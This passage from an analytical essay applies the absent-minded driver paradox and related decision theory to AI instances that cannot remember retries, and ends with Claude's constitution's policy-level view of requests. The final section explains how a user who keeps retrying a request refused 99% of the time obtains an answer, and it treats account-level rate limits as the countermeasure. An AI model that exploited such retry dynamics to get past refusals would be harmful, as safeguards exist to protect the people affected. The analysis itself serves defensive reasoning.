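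With a fixed rule, the driver never gets home. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. Flipping a coin at each junction does better, with an average of 1.25. In general, if the driver continues with chance $p$ at each junction, the average payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope is $4 - 6p$, so the best chance of continuing is $p = 2/3$, which is worth $4/3$.

The driver has to randomise separately at each junction, because using one coin flip in the bar to decide every junction gives only an average of the two fixed rules' payoffs, which is at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can't beat the best fixed rule unless a single path passes through two decision points that the agent can't tell apart. When one does, there are always payoffs for which randomising is strictly better. An example is a single reward at the end of a path that needs different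 actions at two such points. A random rule will sometimes follow that path, which no fixed rule can do.

### The dispute at the junction

Suppose the driver can't randomise, plans to continue, and reaches a junction. It is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to have an average payoff of 2, while continuing has a payoff of 1. The driver now wants to change the plan despite having learned nothing, since they knew in the bar that they would reach a junction. But a driver who would exit here would also have exited at the first junction, so this must be the first junction, where exiting has a payoff of 0. Continuing is then better, which returns the driver to the original plan and the same argument for exiting.

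Randomising doesn't settle the matter. A driver who continues with chance 2/3 makes on average three visits to the first junction for every two to the second, and so should believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first. If the driver can now pick a new $p$ for this junction and any later one, the average payoff seems to be

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. But the 3/5 came from the old rule and doesn't fit the new one. The only rule that survives this kind of review is to continue with chance 4/9, and in the bar that rule is worth only about 1.19.

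Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". In their view, a driver at one junction decides only what to do there and must take the choice at the other junction as given. Suppose that choice is to continue with chance 2/3, so the driver is at the first junction with chance 3/5 and at the second with chance 2/5. Exiting now yields 4 at the second junction and 0 at the first, which averages $\tfrac{2}{5} \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing yields 1 at the second junction. At the first, it leads to the second, where the driver gets $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 2$ on average. Continuing therefore also averages $\tfrac{3}{5} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5} \times 1 = 1.6$. The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

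In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai points out a weakness in this test. If the driver can randomise, the best plan always passes, but in some problems worse plans pass too. If the driver can't randomise, no plan passes, even though always continuing is the best one available. Dai proposes that the driver instead remember or recompute the best plan at each junction and follow it, without using the probability of being at the first junction.

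In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) are not persuaded by their critics. They question the assumption that a driver's change of mind at one junction reveals nothing about his choice at the other, where the circumstances are identical. They also reply to Gilboa (1997), who argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* for treating the driver as two separate agents, so that nobody meets the same decision twice on one path. Piccione and Rubinstein object that one agent could then always exit while the other always continues. If each is equally likely to come first, the average payoff is 2, which a single absent-minded driver can't achieve.

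The disagreement is about what a choice at the junction controls. For an AI model that receives identical text each time, each side is partly right. The word the model draws affects only this attempt, as Aumann and colleagues assume. But the odds of drawing it come from a computation that will run again on the same text, so an instance can't change its odds for one attempt only. An agent that chooses the odds by the value of the whole plan, as the driver does in the bar, doesn't have to take a side. Piccione and Rubinstein can't resolve the paradox, but in their original paper they call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

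### Why long series seem to favour boldness

The earlier example offered a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.2. Suppose that 90% of decisions get one attempt and 10% get 50, that the acceptor keeps the best result, and that failures have no lasting effects. An instance sees only the choice and cannot tell whether it is the only attempt or one of 50.

Out of 1,000 decisions, 900 are single attempts and the other 100 are long series totaling 5,000 attempts. A randomly chosen attempt therefore has a $5{,}000/5{,}900$, or 85%, chance of belonging to a long series, even though only 10% of decisions involve one. The table shows what happens if every attempt is bold.

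| Type of decision | Decisions | Attempts | Reward actually earned | Reward if every attempt gets credit for its whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 50 attempts | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,900 | 2,800 | 51,800 |
| Average | | | 2.8 per decision | 8.8 per attempt |

Someone planning in advance rejects the bold policy because it earns 2.8 on average, while the safe policy earns 5. An instance in the middle of an attempt might reason that it is probably in a long series, where boldness earns almost exactly 10. It then values the bold policy at $0.15 \times 2 + 0.85 \times 10$, or about 8.8, and accepts it. If every instance reasons this way, the 1,000 decisions earn 2,800 instead of the 5,000 they would have earned under the safe policy.

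The mistake is in the last column, where the instance counts the 10 from a long series for each of the 50 attempts, although the series earns it only once. Dividing the 10 among the attempts gives each one 0.2. The bold policy then earns $2{,}800/5{,}900 = 0.47$ per attempt, and the safe policy $5{,}000/5{,}900 = 0.85$. These are in the same ratio as 2.8 and 5, so an instance that counts this way agrees with the planner.

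The absent-minded driver can make the same mistake. Under the best plan, three trips on average earn 4 in total and include five visits to a junction. All of the payoff comes from trips that reach the second junction, so crediting every visit with its whole trip's payoff counts that 4 twice and makes the trip seem worth $8/5 = 1.6$ at a junction. Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein quote, observe that the driver would refuse an offer of 4/3 there, having considered it fair in the bar. In the comments on Dai's post, pengvado calculates that a driver who maximises the inflated figure continues with probability 0.53 instead of 0.67. Another comment corrects this by counting each trip's payoff at only one of the junctions, which gives $4p - 3p^2$ again whichever junction the driver uses.

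Miscounting does more harm when an agent can rewrite its own rule. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a program that computes the driver's policy at a junction and then offers to replace itself with another fixed policy. Suppose the replacement continues with probability 1/3. At the junction, the driver calculates that the replacement is worth 1.8 and the current policy 1.6, so the driver accepts. But accepting at the first junction lowers the driver's average payoff per trip from 4/3 to 1.

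### When the 85% is the right figure

The agent is correct to believe that an attempt is 85% likely to belong to a long series, even though the probability was 10% before it was asked to act. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. In its example, a passenger rides in a car that exits or continues with equal chance at each of two junctions. Before the trip, the car has a 1/2 chance of taking the first exit. Over many trips, however, only about 1/3 of junction visits belong to trips that take the first exit, because every trip that passes the first junction includes two visits.

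The result depends on which payoffs the 85% multiplies, as Piccione and Rubinstein show with a bet. A person faces a decision either once or twice, with equal probability, and cannot tell which case they are in. Each time, they are offered a bet that wins \$1.10 in the one-visit case and loses \$1 in the two-visit case. If they give each case a probability of 1/2 whenever the decision comes up, they accept every time, and end up winning \$1.10 half the time and losing \$2 half the time. Weighting each case by its number of visits gives the one-visit case a probability of only 1/3, which shows that the bet loses money on average.

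The right weight on long series is therefore 85% for anything incurred on every attempt, such as the retry cost or persistent harm, and 10% for a reward that arrives once per decision. An instance that uses 10% for both will underestimate the harm of a bold policy, since 85% of that harm would come from long series.

The weights can also depend on the policy. In the example, all 50 attempts take place whatever happens, as in best-of-n. If a series instead stops at the first success, a bold policy takes five attempts on average in the long decisions, which then account for only 36% of all attempts. A safe policy never needs a second attempt, so their share is 10%. An instance therefore has to evaluate each policy using the probabilities that policy produces, rather than settling on a probability before choosing a policy.

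### A little boldness

The planner has so far compared only two policies, always safe and always bold. A third is to be bold occasionally. We can see why this helps by using the method of Aumann and colleagues to work out what one attempt adds when all the others stay the same.

If every other attempt is safe, switching one attempt to the gamble loses 3 on average when it is the only attempt. In a series of 50 it gains 1 on average, because another attempt still supplies the 5 if the gamble fails. Weighting these results by 15% and 85% gives an average gain of about 0.4. But if every other attempt is a gamble, one more adds almost nothing to a long series and still loses 3 on average when it is the only attempt. So the agent can improve on either fixed policy by switching one attempt.

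If each attempt is bold with chance $x$, the value per decision is very nearly

$$0.9(5 - 3x) + 0.1\big(10 - 5(1-0.2x)^{50}\big).$$

This value peaks at 5.06, when $x$ is about 6%. A long series then contains about three bold attempts and has a 47% chance of earning the 10, while a bold attempt rarely harms a single decision. The improvement over always playing safe is small, but no fixed policy can achieve it.

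### Two doors

Randomness matters far more when the agent doesn't know which action is right, as with the ten door codes. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent without memory gets five attempts. If it always picks the left door, it wins half the time, and more attempts don't help. If it flips a coin on each attempt, it fails only when all five flips pick the wrong door, so it wins with chance

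$$1 - 0.5^5 = 97\%.$$

Flipping a coin doesn't lower the chance of winning if there is only one attempt, because any choice then wins half the time. The agent has to flip again on each attempt, though, since a fixed random seed brings the chance back to 50%.

The right amount of randomness depends on how much the agent knows. Suppose the prize is behind the left door with chance 0.8. If the agent picks left with chance $x$ on each of $n$ attempts, it wins with chance

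$$1 - 0.8(1-x)^n - 0.2x^n.$$

| Attempts | Best chance of picking the left door | Chance of winning | Chance if always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 98% | 80% |
| 50 | 51% | nearly 100% | 80% |

With many attempts, the agent should almost ignore which door is more likely, since it can lose only by never trying one of them. But with two attempts, choosing with a fair coin wins only 75% of the time, less than always picking left. Randomizing here can also lower the chance of winning if the agent is wrong about the number of attempts. The best policy for five attempts wins only 55% of the time when there is just one.

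An agent with memory doesn't need any of this, because it can try the left door, then the right one, and be certain to win within two attempts.

### What changes when the context reveals a retry

Restorations are often incomplete, so an instance may be able to tell that it is not the first. The failed reply may still be in the conversation, or the user may have written "try again". A file may have a later date than the task implies. The prompt may even include a note that someone will compare 50 drafts and keep the best.

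An agent that knows which kind of decision it faces can use a different policy for each. In the example with the safe 5, it plays safe in single decisions and takes the risk in long series, which is worth $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 5.5$ per decision. Knowing the number of the attempt also helps, even if the agent can't remember the others. Two copies at the two doors are certain to win if they follow the rule "odd numbers go left, even numbers go right". They can use their numbers to divide the labour, which Piccione and Rubinstein said a single absent-minded driver couldn't do.

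A clue is useful even if it appears only some of the time. Suppose a clue appears at random in half the attempts in long series and never in single decisions. An attempt without a clue still has a 74% chance of belonging to a long series, but the agent should play safe on it. If the attempt does belong to a long series, the agent will see the clue in about 25 of the other attempts and be bold in those, and together they are almost certain to succeed. This policy is worth just under 5.5, nearly as much as full knowledge.

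False clues are a problem because a single decision has no other attempts to make up for a failed gamble. Here, being bold whenever the clue appears beats always playing safe only if the clue appears by mistake in fewer than about 18% of single decisions. The absence of clues doesn't show that an attempt is the first, since a good restoration would have removed them. Even a reliable clue shows only that there are other attempts, not that a failed one will be erased.

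### Many senders and one sender who retries

Anthropic applies the planner's view to its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. For borderline requests, it suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because many people with different intentions write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

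The constitution's example is a question about which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most of the 1,000 users who send it are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can say which chemicals not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking want to do harm, because the possible harm is low or the other users benefit a lot.

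This calculation covers many senders, each of whom uses the reply they get. If an answer is worth 1 to every honest sender and one in 1,000 senders would do harm of size $H$ with it, answering is right when $H < 999$. As with the company that answers customers, having more senders doesn't change the decision.

The case is different when the same sender retries. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. A malicious user who keeps asking, like the scammer, has a 1% chance of getting an answer on the first attempt but a 63% chance of getting one within 100 attempts. If a request is too dangerous to answer, the model therefore has to refuse it practically every time.

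Retries can also lead to too much caution, through the same double counting as before. Suppose 999 honest users ask a question once, while one malicious user sends it 1,000 times because the model keeps refusing. If $H$ is 100, an instance that counts the full harm for each malicious message compares a benefit of 999 with a harm of 100,000 and refuses. But the malicious user needs only one answer and would stop after getting it, so the correct comparison is 999 against 100, and the model should answer. The constitution's exercise avoids this mistake because it counts users rather than messages. Counting messages is right only if each answer does new harm, as when a scammer wants a new phishing email for every victim.

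In a third case, one sender splits a harmful task into many innocent-looking messages, each of which may be harmless alone. Anthropic notes that thinking in policies can help here. On honesty, Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks with so many people, so a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

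The company that runs a model can count a sender's earlier attempts even when each instance sees only one message. The constitution says that Claude need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude can have independent safeguards. One such safeguard is a limit on how often an account may repeat a refused request, which works even when no instance has a record of the earlier refusals.
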